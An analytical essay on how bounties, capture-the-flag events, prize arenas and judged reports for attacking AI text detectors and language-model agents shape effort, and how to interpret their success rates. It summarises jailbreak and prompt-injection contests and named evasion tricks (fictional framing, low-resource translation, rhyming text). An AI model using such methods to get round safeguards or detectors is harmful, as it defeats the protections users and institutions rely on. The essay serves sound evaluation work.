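GPTZero says its detector wrongly flags about 1 in 4,000 human texts overall, and 1 in 50,000 essay-length ones. If the 1 in 4,000 rate holds for the texts someone scans, finding one false positive takes 4,000 texts on average, so the $100 bounty is worth 2.5 cents per text. At 1 in 50,000, the $1,000 prize is worth 2 cents per text, and less if other people are also searching. Few people would paste in passages by hand for that. The offer makes more sense for someone who can run a large archive through the detector automatically, and GPTZero gives free credits for this to researchers who apply.

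A sensible hunter would guess which kinds of writing the detector gets wrong, perhaps legal notices or formulaic reports, and search those instead of scanning at random. The finds would help GPTZero improve the model, which is one of its stated aims. But nobody could estimate a false positive rate from them, because hunters report the passages that the detector flagged and not the thousands it got right. A year without a successful claim could mean that the detector is excellent or that hardly anyone looked.

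The bounty also excludes passages that the detector labels "mixed", even though a student who wrote their own essay may still face awkward questions if it gets that label.

GPTZero sets no limit on how many passages one person may submit for $100 each. Someone who discovers that the detector tends to misclassify a particular columnist's work could send in dozens of that columnist's articles, unless the company rejects them as repeats. GPTZero also offers $1,000 a month for the best published research finding that uses its detector. A study of evasion could apparently win, since the company praises a test against humanizers as an example. But GPTZero picks the winner and publicises the work, so entrants may think a flattering result is more likely to win.

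Another detector company, Originality.ai, does offer to pay for evasion. In *AI Detector False Positive and Bypass Bounty Program*, Gillham asks for methods that consistently get past the detector, with exact steps that the company's staff can reproduce. Rewarding methods avoids a weakness of ranked contests, where 50 texts that use one trick can earn 50 points. But the company decides whether to pay, and how much, only after seeing the method. A person who expects to spend 20 hours on a new attack would probably want to know the reward first. Only paying customers can take part, and the standard reward for a false positive is $100 in credit, at most once a month.

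0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, a Mozilla-backed programme for faults in generative AI, publishes its rewards, which are $500 for low-severity findings and $2,500 for medium-severity ones. Its staff judge severity by what an attack can do, how reliably it works and how many AI systems it affects. The larger reward therefore gives participants a reason to show that their attacks work on many AI systems, which a contest with one visible detector doesn't do.

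### Duplicate reports

Companies that run bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a fault, so others can work for weeks and get nothing. In *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) cite research that puts duplicates at 30% to 40% of bug bounty submissions. They add that hunters have responded by rushing to new programmes and going after easier bugs and higher payments. Those figures predate current AI tools, which make it much quicker to find bugs and write reports.

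Reviewing reports also costs money. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its public programme since December 2017, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. Its staff therefore handled about five submissions for each one that earned a payment.

Duplicated work can still benefit the company by making it more likely that someone finds a flaw. Suppose two hunters each have an independent 60% chance of finding the same flaw, and the first to report it receives a $2,500 bounty. If both find it, each is equally likely to be first. Adding the second hunter raises the company's chance of learning about the flaw from 60% to 84%, for the same bounty, but lowers each hunter's expected payment from $1,500 to $1,050. If the work takes $1,200 worth of a hunter's time, it is worth doing alone but not against a rival, and a hunter who can't see what others are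 working on may not know whether there is a rival.

Duplicates are also harder to define for detectors than for software. Two software reports are duplicates if one repair fixes both bugs. Two evasive essays may share no sentences and still exploit the same weakness, and the company may not discover this until it has retrained the detector on one of them. Gillham's rules exclude exact duplicates and issues the company already knows about, so the staff must decide most of the difficult cases.

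### Capture-the-flag events

In a capture-the-flag event, players solve security puzzles. Each puzzle has a "flag", usually a secret piece of text, that they can obtain only by solving the puzzle. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied ai_gon3_rogu3, a ten-day event that the companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Players had to make each of 11 AI systems reveal protected information or give a wrong output.

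Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one puzzle, and Bozdemir and colleagues call these the active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory puzzle, 61% the hardest regular puzzle and 34% the final one. The typical active player solved 10 of the 11 puzzles, and 72 players solved all 11.

The 98% overstates the success rate, because anyone who tried the first puzzle, failed and left isn't counted as active. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the first puzzle and 15% solved the last. Many of those who didn't solve the first puzzle may never have tried it, so the success rate among people who did try it lies somewhere between 42% and 98%.

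The figures for the last puzzle are more informative because the organisers also recorded who opened it. Of the 170 active players who opened it, 74 (44%) solved it. All 124 players who solved at least ten puzzles in total tried the last one, and 73 solved it. Of the other 93, only 46 tried it and one solved it. This suggests that the last system's layered defences stopped nearly all the weaker players and many of the strongest, which is useful for a defender to know.

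Comparisons between kinds of puzzle are less reliable. Active players averaged 82.5% on the two puzzles about wrong outputs and 74.6% on the nine about protected information, and Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that manipulating a model's output is easier. Most of the gap comes from the final puzzle, one of the nine, which the organisers made difficult on purpose. The average for the other eight is about 80%.

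Once players have a flag, they have no reason to look for another way to get it, so they move on to the next puzzle. With so many people solving the same 11 puzzles, the organisers collect many solutions to each. Still, a few teams solved the final puzzle without a feature its designers had expected them to need. The organisers accepted these solutions because they graded only the outcome.

An evasion contest could use the same format by asking players to get a particular essay past a detector while keeping ten listed facts in it. Organisers could set the same task for several detectors and compare how many players succeeded against each. They would learn which detectors are harder to evade, but not much about how many different weaknesses each has.

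Players can also reduce duplicate work by forming teams. Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 17 members of the five best teams in picoCTF 2019, a two-week event with 124 puzzles. More than 18,000 teams solved at least one puzzle, and 13 solved all 124. The leading teams mostly gave each member a speciality, such as cryptography, and recruited people to fill the gaps. One player said this had eliminated double work. The top three teams worked entirely online, and some of their members had never worked together before.

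Cuevas and colleagues suggest that bounty programmes should let people form teams in the same way. It's a reasonable idea, but they interviewed only the winners. Teams ranked around 5,000th may have had specialists too, so the interviews can't show that specialising made the difference. Specialising also prevents duplicate work only within a team, since all 13 teams that finished solved the same 124 puzzles.

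CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced an online game about manipulating AI agents, with a $100,000 prize pool and entry open to "anyone who can type". The open entry should attract a broader crowd than picoCTF, where only American school students could win money.

### Prize arenas

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where people try to make AI models break their rules. Its biggest published contest took place in March and April 2025, with money from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked AI agents without knowing which company's model they faced. They scored a "break" when they got one model to do one forbidden thing from a list that grew every week.

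Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divides the $171,800 in prizes as follows:

- $86,000 by rank, for the participants with the most breaks in each period and overall, down to 100th place
- $45,000 in three equal pools, each split evenly among all the breaks in its period
- $25,800 in bonuses of $300 for the first person to achieve every break in a given week's list on one model
- $10,000 for the 20 people who found the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request
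- $5,000 for newcomers, with $100 each for the first 50 to score a break

Only half of the money depended on the main rankings, so someone with no hope of reaching the top 100 could still earn a share of the pools. This should have reduced the discouragement that a steep ranking causes. New targets every week also gave latecomers a fresh start. The ten people with the most breaks could get a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or the institute, which may have been worth more to some of them than the cash.

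The amount the pools pay for each success depends on how many successes all participants have in total. In Gray Swan's example, $15,000 is split across 3,000 breaks, so each is worth $5 and someone with 50 breaks gets $250. With 15,000 breaks, each is worth $1 and the same person gets $50. That is below the $100 minimum for a payout, so unless they had won something else, they would have to wait for a future contest. As in Tullock's model, each participant's reward depends on their share of the total, so one person's success slightly reduces the value of everyone else's.

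Participants earned nothing more for making the same model take the same forbidden action again, even with a new method. They earned more for using one method on another model or for another forbidden action. The rules therefore rewarded covering many targets and finding methods that transfer, but not devising many different methods. LLMail-Inject had the same limitation.

Detector contests could copy the $10,000 for refusals of harmless requests by setting aside part of their money for human texts that the detector wrongly flags. An AI agent that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, and so is a detector that flags everything, despite its perfect detection rate. Rewarding participants for finding both evasions and false flags would let the builders learn about both kinds of error from the same event.

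*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, or about 900 each, and that more than 62,000 succeeded. AI judges assessed the attempts immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American institutes. Instant feedback carries the same risk of overfitting as a leaderboard. Appeals correct only the mistakes that hurt participants, who have no reason to contest a success they didn't deserve.

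The rules also banned automated tools. This kept the contest fair to people who can't write software and meant that a person wrote every attack. A detector contest with the same ban would leave out the commercial humanizers that many real evaders use.

### How effort spread over the targets

Zou and colleagues warn that the success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model was added late to the 2025 contest. By then, participants had spent weeks practising on other models and could start with attacks that had already worked.

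*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about effort in a later Gray Swan contest, which had $40,000 in prizes and 13 models. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts. They could look at a model's answer before deciding whether to send the attempt to the judges, and they sent about a quarter of their attempts. Of the attempts they sent, 8,648 succeeded.

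The organisers gave every participant a different set of code names for the models and listed them alphabetically, so the model at the top of the list was effectively random. This seems to have spread participants fairly evenly. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, so participants tried about four of the 13 on average. Attempts were less even, with 19,600 on the easiest model to break and 12,000 on the hardest. Participants may have favoured the models they thought they were most likely to break next, although two models are not enough to establish this.

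Effort was much less even across people. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One of them supplied a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios. One would expect this from prizes that reward breaks on new targets, but for an organiser the family is closer to one discovery than to 63.

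Before counting, the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same target, so changing a comma was enough to make an attack count as new. They kept attacks that reused a strategy because they saw no clearly right way to remove them. Large collections of attacks can therefore contain fewer ideas than their size suggests, and training on them doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack.

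Gray Swan relaunched the arena in October 2026 with a contest worth $300,000, its largest yet. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did in 2024, when the best participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. As a result, fewer people are able and willing to take part. About 15,000 people belong to the arena's online community, but Fredrikson said the number would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep members interested.

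Larger prizes may therefore be partly a response to harder targets, as well as a way to attract more people. Gray Swan also tries to train its own attackers through *Proving Ground*, which sets weekly practice challenges that build a public record and can lead to paid testing work. ELOQUENT, which has struggled to find attackers for PAN's detectors, might benefit from something similar between its annual editions.

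### Other ways to rank attackers

Some organisers offer a ranking without advertising any cash. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* describes a game in which players try to make chatbots use forbidden words. Thousands of people played it. The ranking works like a chess rating, with separate ratings for the player (a), the model (m) and the task (t):

chance that the player wins = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵐ⁺ᵗ)

After each round, the player's rating changes in proportion to the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. A win with a predicted chance of 10% therefore adds nine times as many points as a win with a predicted chance of 90%. A player can't climb far by repeating easy wins, and loses few points for failing against a hard target.

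This could help detector contests where attackers face different detectors or different versions of one. If Ana attacked version 1 and Ben attacked version 2, the organisers could rate the two versions as separate opponents and compare Ana and Ben on one scale, provided enough other people had attacked both versions. The ratings would also show which version was harder to evade. But they would not reward variety, since a player gains just as much by repeating the same trick.

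Tie-break rules can also affect what participants try. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the telecoms industry body GSMA, a higher success rate helps to break ties, and if success rates are equal, the earlier finisher ranks higher. Failed attempts carry no other penalty, but a participant who expects a close finish has a reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail, which are often the ones that reveal something new.

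### Judged reports

Automatic scoring requires organisers to decide in advance what counts as success. Judges can instead read a written report and decide how important the finding is. The AI Village ran a contest of this kind at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2024. Participants received a language model and its model card, a document describing the model's abilities and limitations, and had to find flaws that the card didn't mention.

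CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published one winner's account of how judges shaped the work. The winner first got the model to give a single dangerous answer and wrote it up. The judges suggested improvements, the winner added statistics, and the report earned a bounty. On the second day, the organisers introduced a higher reward for substantial flaws, which required hundreds of samples as evidence. They also stopped accepting non-English reports because the judges had trouble grading them.

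The winner then looked for a problem the model card had missed and found that the model gave invented legal information. The first report contained eight prompts, and the judges replied that it was promising but needed 20. The winner wrote 12 more and received the grand prize for the best single submission. The organisers added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

In a ranked contest, the winner would probably have stopped at the first dangerous answer or been rewarded for finding a hundred more like it. The judges' comments led the winner to a broader problem and better evidence for it. But they also made the result less independent, because the judges assessed a report they had helped to improve. The overnight rule change was hard on anyone who had spent the first day on attacks in Japanese or Korean, and it left the organisers with less information about how the model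 behaves in those languages.

The same format would suit detectors well. Suppose a vendor promises a detection rate of 95%, and a participant suspects that the true rate for AI-written laboratory reports is 90%. A few missed reports would prove nothing, since a 95% rate already allows for missing 5%. The participant would need about 150 reports for an 80% chance of showing the shortfall at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided). A contest that counts individual evasions is unlikely to produce this finding, because it takes so much work to get a single result.

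Kaggle's 2025 contest on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, also relied on judges. Durner, one of the prize winners, writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest received more than 600 submissions and that the jurors, who came from leading AI companies, volunteered their time. Fifteen teams later presented their work at a workshop. Durner's favourite project included code with clear instructions, an analysis of what happened inside the model, and evidence that the same weakness affected another OpenAI model, none of which would have earned extra points in a contest that counted successful attacks.

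The drawback is the time jurors spend reading. If a juror needs half an hour per report, 600 reports take 300 hours, or 600 hours if two jurors read each one. Participants also face more uncertainty than on a leaderboard, because they can't tell how their report compares until the end. Durner mentions the slim odds of winning and seems pleasantly surprised that so many people entered.

### Paid testers with assigned topics

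An organiser can also pay testers by the hour and assign each one a topic. At $50 an hour, a detector company with $10,000 could buy 200 hours of work, or ten hours on each of 20 kinds of text. Testers would then examine laboratory reports and cover letters even if product reviews were much easier to get past the detector. In a ranked contest with the same budget, nearly everyone might work on product reviews.

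Hired testers can also record their failures. Ten hours of failed attempts on cover letters would be useful information about the detector, but a contestant who was failing would switch to something else. However, a tester on an hourly wage earns nothing extra for a brilliant attack and may stop at the obvious ones. A small bonus for each new method would help, though it would also draw testers back towards the topics where new methods are easy to find.

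There seems to be no published study of detectors that reports how much paid testers covered, what they cost or how varied their attacks were. The closest evidence comes from conventional computer security. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a December 2025 study with Stanford University in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at breaking into real systems with permission, and cost much less. The study did not compare wages with prizes, but it suggests that organisers could leave much of the routine coverage to AI agents and pay people to look for what the agents miss.

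Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* reports on a test of Pangram that one journalist planned and ran with 2,154 samples. Of these, 588 were an adversarial set that exploited a weakness found in preliminary testing, and Pangram labelled 86% of that set as human. The journalist was still "relatively impressed" with the detector's overall performance. A leaderboard would have shown the 86% and probably nothing else, because a contestant has no reason to submit the other 1,566 samples.

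Some of the paid work is private. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards. Gray Swan also invites its best public participants to join paid projects. If those testers find more than the public does, this may be because they were already the best attackers rather than because a wage works better than a prize.

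### Comparing the designs

No available study runs two of these designs on the same system with similar participants, which limits every comparison in this section. Gray Swan came close when it held a small contest at DEF CON in 2025, on the platform it uses for its large ones. It offered four prizes of $250 for the submissions that most impressed a panel of judges, and told participants that creativity and persistence would count for more than speed. But the task and the crowd differed from those in the large contests, so the results can't show the effect of changing the prizes.

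Costs are just as hard to compare. Prize money per success was about $3 in Gray Swan's 2025 contest and $5 in the later one, against at least $100 for a false positive from GPTZero. But many of the arena's successes were variations on one attack, whereas a genuine false positive from a good detector may be very rare. The figures also leave out what the organisers spent on judges, staff and computing.

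A fair test would randomly assign volunteers to different payment rules with equal budgets, have them all try to evade the same detector, and count the distinct methods found under each rule. Until someone runs such a test, differences in participants and targets confound any ranking of the designs. The table therefore lists what each design rewards and produces but does not rank them.

| Design | What earns money or rank | Who takes part | What participants are led to do | What data result |
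|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked detector contest | A better score than other teams | Research teams and hobbyists, sometimes very few | Raise the score by any permitted means and keep methods secret | Many entries fitted to one formula and one set of detectors |
| Bounty | Each accepted fault, usually only the first report of it | Anyone for GPTZero, paying customers for Originality.ai | Search where faults seem likely, and report quickly | Checked examples of failure, without a count of what people searched |
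| Capture-the-flag event | Each solved puzzle, often with speed as a tie-breaker | 217 active players out of 504 registered in ai_gon3_rogu3 | Solve each puzzle once and move on | Success rates and times for each puzzle, with many solutions to the same few tasks |
| Prize arena | Rank, each new break, being first, being new | Nearly 2,000 people in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, 464 in a later one | Use a working attack on as many targets as possible | Very large collections that include failures and many near copies |
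| Judged reports | The judges' opinion of a finding and its evidence | Convention visitors at DEF CON, and more than 600 submissions on Kaggle | Look for broad problems, explain them and collect samples | A small number of well-documented findings, after a lot of reading |
| Paid testers | Hours worked or topics covered | Professionals, or the best participants from earlier contests | Cover every assigned topic, including unpromising ones | Planned coverage with failures on record, though little of it is public |

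## What a contest result says about a detector

A contest can prove that a detector has a weakness. If a participant disguises an AI-written essay so that the detector classifies it as human, and other people can repeat the trick, we don't need statistics to know that it works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this kind of red-teaming result an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that researchers often go beyond the evidence when they treat success rates as measurements of a system's safety.

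How often people evade a detector in ordinary use is much harder to estimate from a contest. Entrants tend to be people who enjoy breaking systems or are good at it. They choose the targets that look easiest and repeat whatever works.

Suppose a detector misses 3% of unaltered AI-written essays, and a contestant finds a rewriting method that gets 60% of such essays past it. If one in ten of the AI-written essays at a university was rewritten this way, the detector misses 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 60% = 8.7% of them. If half were, it misses 31.5%. The contest provides only the 60% figure, and only for essays like the ones in the contest. It doesn't show how many students use the method.

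The choice of targets can matter as much as the attack. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI had three AI models imitate the style of particular authors, and ran the 297 resulting passages through commercial detectors. Pangram missed 10% of them. It missed 1% of the fiction but 25% of the scientific writing, and 48% of the scientific writing by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI had fixed the mix of passages in advance. Contestants with a free choice would probably have found the last combination within days and submitted little else, and the leaderboard would have shown something near 48% for the same detector and the same method. (That figure is itself shaky, since it comes from 16 of 33 passages and is the highest of nine combinations.)

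### The Indicator audit

The 86% success rate in Indicator's June 2026 audit of Pangram is easy to misread, because it measures how often a trick worked that the journalist already knew to be effective. Pangram tended to classify AI text as human if the text rhymed or repeated itself, and the 588 adversarial samples exploited this.

Dividing the misses in that set by all 2,154 samples in the audit gives 23%, but that number is no better because it depends on how many samples of each kind the journalist made.

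How much the weakness matters depends on who uses the detector. If one in 1,000 AI-written laboratory reports rhymes or repeats itself enough to trigger the weakness, the share that a university misses rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. A poetry magazine might miss most of the AI-written poems it receives. The 86% is therefore consistent with the journalist's good opinion of the detector overall. The journalist was more concerned that people treat its verdicts as final.

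### Attempts, targets and participants

The same contest can produce very different attack success rates depending on which denominator the organisers choose. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* ranks the AI models from its 2025 contest by successful attacks per chat. Participants made 1,636 successful attacks in 112,513 chats with the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a rate of 1.45%. The leaderboard also lists the first person to complete each week's full list of forbidden actions on each model, and someone completed each of the four lists on this one. The success rate per forbidden action is therefore 100%.

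Five participants tied for first place with 924 successes each. The contest had 44 forbidden actions, and 924 is 44 × 21, so these five apparently succeeded at every action on each of 21 models.

Even as a success rate per chat, 1.45% is probably too low, because a participant scores only once for each forbidden action on each model, while every chat counts in the denominator. Someone who succeeds in the first chat and then tries 99 variations adds one success and 100 chats, even if all the variations work.

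Suppose, all the same, that every attempt has probability p of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1.45%, the chance that at least one of k = 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9855^50, or about 52%. A defender's claim that the system resists more than 98% of attempts and an attacker's claim that an afternoon of 50 attempts works about half the time would therefore both be true.

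### Why attempts are not independent

The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate because some targets are much easier than others. If one essay in ten has a 14.5% chance of getting past a detector on each attempt and the other nine have no chance, the average is still 1.45%. But after 50 attempts on each essay, nearly all the easy ones have got through and none of the hard ones have, so the success rate is about 10% instead of the 52% the formula predicts.

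Real targets are less extreme. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, α, determines how many targets are nearly unbreakable. The middle column below uses α = 0.4, a value from one of the paper's simulations, again with an average of 1.45%.

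| Attempts per essay | All essays equally hard | Difficulty follows a Beta distribution | Nine in ten essays unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45% | 1.45% | 1.45% |
| 10 | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| 50 | 52% | 34% | 10% |
| 200 | 95% | 57% | 10% |

In the first column, the share of essays that have not yet got through halves with every 48 further attempts. In the Beta model, that share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^−α. With α = 0.4, the attacker then has to increase the total number of attempts almost sixfold to halve it.

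Repeating a failed approach also lowers the success rate. A chatbot may answer the same request differently each time, but a detector usually gives the same text the same score, so submitting a text 50 times amounts to one attempt. Submitting 50 light edits of one failed rewrite may not be much more informative.

Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker starts with a 1.45% chance and improves steadily to 5% by the 50th attempt, the chance of at least one success rises from 52% to about 81%. Contests encourage such improvement because they give feedback and reward persistence. The 52% could therefore be too high for an average person facing a random target and far too low for a skilled person who has chosen their target. I expect differences between targets to matter more in a large crowd of casual entrants, and learning to matter more among the leaders.

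### Comparing attacks that had different numbers of tries

The success rates of two attacks are comparable only if both attacks had the same number of attempts, since more attempts mean more successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack on a chatbot and 31% for an older one. The study counted a request as a success for the new attack if any of 392 responses succeeded, but allowed the older attack only one response. They compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and an old one by three-year survival.

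Changing the test conditions can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested one attack that wraps a request in a fictional story and another that keeps rewording it. The story attack succeeded 32% of the time with one response, and the rewording attack 64% with up to 25. When each was allowed at most five responses, the rates were 66% for the story and 16% for the rewording. The change also cut the rewording attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

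A fair test also needs a baseline with the same number of tries but no attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unaltered harmful requests up to 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied answers, it complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The equivalent baseline for a detector is to have a model write 50 ordinary essays on a topic and keep the one with the lowest detector score. If the detector misses 1% of such essays at random, this works about 40% of the time, so an evasion method given 50 tries helps only if it succeeds more often than that.

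A contest result also depends on what counts as a success. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages such as Zulu succeeded 96% of the time if any reply without a refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% of the time if the reply had to be specific and convincing. Many of the replies just translated the request back into English. An evasion contest with a weak check on meaning can likewise count texts that evade the detector but no longer say what the original said.

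### Six images out of 300

Ranks are less certain than they look. In the black-box track of the watermark contest, the top two teams had detection scores of 0.043 and 0.063, which means the detector still flagged about 13 of the winner's 300 images and 19 of the runner-up's. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, describe this six-image gap as a 31.7% improvement.

The winner removed more watermarks on those 300 images, but it is less clear whether it would do so again on 300 new ones. Because both teams worked on the same images, the right test is a paired comparison, which looks only at the images on which their results differed. This accounts for the fact that some watermarks are hard for everybody to remove. The separate 95% confidence intervals for the two scores, roughly 2.6% to 7.3% and 4.1% to 9.7%, overlap a good deal, but comparing them does not account for the shared images.

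| Images flagged for both teams | Flagged only for the winner | Flagged only for the runner-up | Probability of a split at least this uneven if the teams are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 12 | 1 | 7 | 7% |
| 0 | 13 | 19 | 38% |

The lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the detector also flagged the runner-up's version of every image on which the winner failed. The leaderboard doesn't show whether it did. (The winner also had better image quality, so its overall lead may be safer than this comparison suggests.)

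Comparing two entrants item by item usually gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them, because entrants tend to fail on the same items. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading AI models on popular tests. Two systems can therefore be ranked reliably even when the intervals around their scores overlap, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out.

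With many entrants, organisers can estimate the uncertainty of the whole ranking by resampling. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOTA or Luck?* for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 173 AI systems on 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of about 270 tasks, ranked all the systems again and recorded how the order changed. Two systems tied for first with 79.2%, but either could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 systems were too close to separate. They also estimate that luck inflated the leaders' score by 0.9 percentage points, more than the typical margin by which a new system took the lead in 2025.

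Some organisers already publish such figures. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) gives each team a range of plausible ranks and the probability that it would beat the team ranked directly below it. Teams in that contest tried to detect false statements by AI models that interpret images.

Resampling items shows only how much a result might vary across similar items. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on questions from 57 school and university subjects. The ranking looked almost certain when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but they could not tell several models apart when they treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects. The watermark contest's beige-box track had 300 images but only two kinds of watermark, so it provides only two observations for predicting which team would do best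 against a third kind.

### The cost of responding to a contest

Evasion contests don't measure false positives. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily Bender (2026) criticises vendors for similarly one-sided reporting, since Pangram has published one case study that counts only missed AI text and another that counts only false positives.

Leaving out the false positive rate matters most after the contest, when the detector's owner has to respond. Lowering the detection threshold is much faster than retraining, and it reduces the published evasion rate. Suppose it also raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Out of 100,000 human-written essays, the number wrongly flagged would rise from 100 to 500.

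Whether accusing an extra 400 innocent students is justified depends on how many evaders the lower threshold catches. Say the same universities also receive 500 essays disguised with the contest's best attack, and the lower threshold catches half of them. The owner then catches 250 more cheats and accuses 400 more innocent students. If 5,000 students use the attack, the same change catches 2,500. The owner can't learn from the contest how many students use the attack.

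A false positive rate of 0.5% is low by most standards. Jabarian and Imas use it as an example of a strict cap, so the detector would still pass. But the harm to the people affected can be serious. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warns that an author can lose a publishing contract and their reputation because of a false positive.

Detecting such a change takes thousands of human texts. The two rates would produce about 25 and 5 false positives in 5,000 texts, a clear difference. Epoch AI's test used only 495 human texts, in which even the higher rate would produce just two or three false positives on average.

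### What organisers need to publish

Most of these problems are fixable if organisers keep good records, and several are impossible to fix afterwards if they don't. To make a result interpretable, they should publish:

- **The detector's version, settings and threshold.** This includes the treatment of intermediate labels. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as detections would have cut Pangram's miss rate on imitated styles from 10.1% to 6.1%.
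- **All attempts, including failures.** Totals for each participant and each target let readers choose their own denominator. Organisers should also give the submission limit and say whether participants saw scores or only verdicts.
- **Who took part and how they chose their targets.** The number who registered, the number who tried and the number who succeeded are all useful.
- **The definition of success.** If software checks whether a rewrite keeps its meaning, organisers should report how often people disagree with it, separately for each leading attack. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with 80% accuracy on two equally vulnerable systems can still report success rates of 60% and 46%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.
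- **The false positive rate at the same threshold,** with the number and type of human texts behind it.
- **Results for unaltered AI text,** with as many tries as the attackers had.
- **Results for each item.** Without these, nobody else can make a paired comparison or calculate the uncertainty of a rank.

Organisers should also run the best attacks on new texts, with one try each and no feedback. This is the closest a contest can get to the situation of someone who copies a published method and hands in the result.

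A useful summary could be short, as in this invented example: "Version 3.2 flagged 10 of 5,000 human essays. Sixty people made 9,000 attempts to disguise 300 AI-written essays. They succeeded 450 times, and 210 of the essays got through at least once. The best method, tried once on each of 300 new essays, succeeded 66 times, compared with 6 for unaltered text." A reader can work out from this that 5% of attempts succeeded, that the group got 70% of the essays through, and that the best method works about 22% of the time for someone who tries it once.
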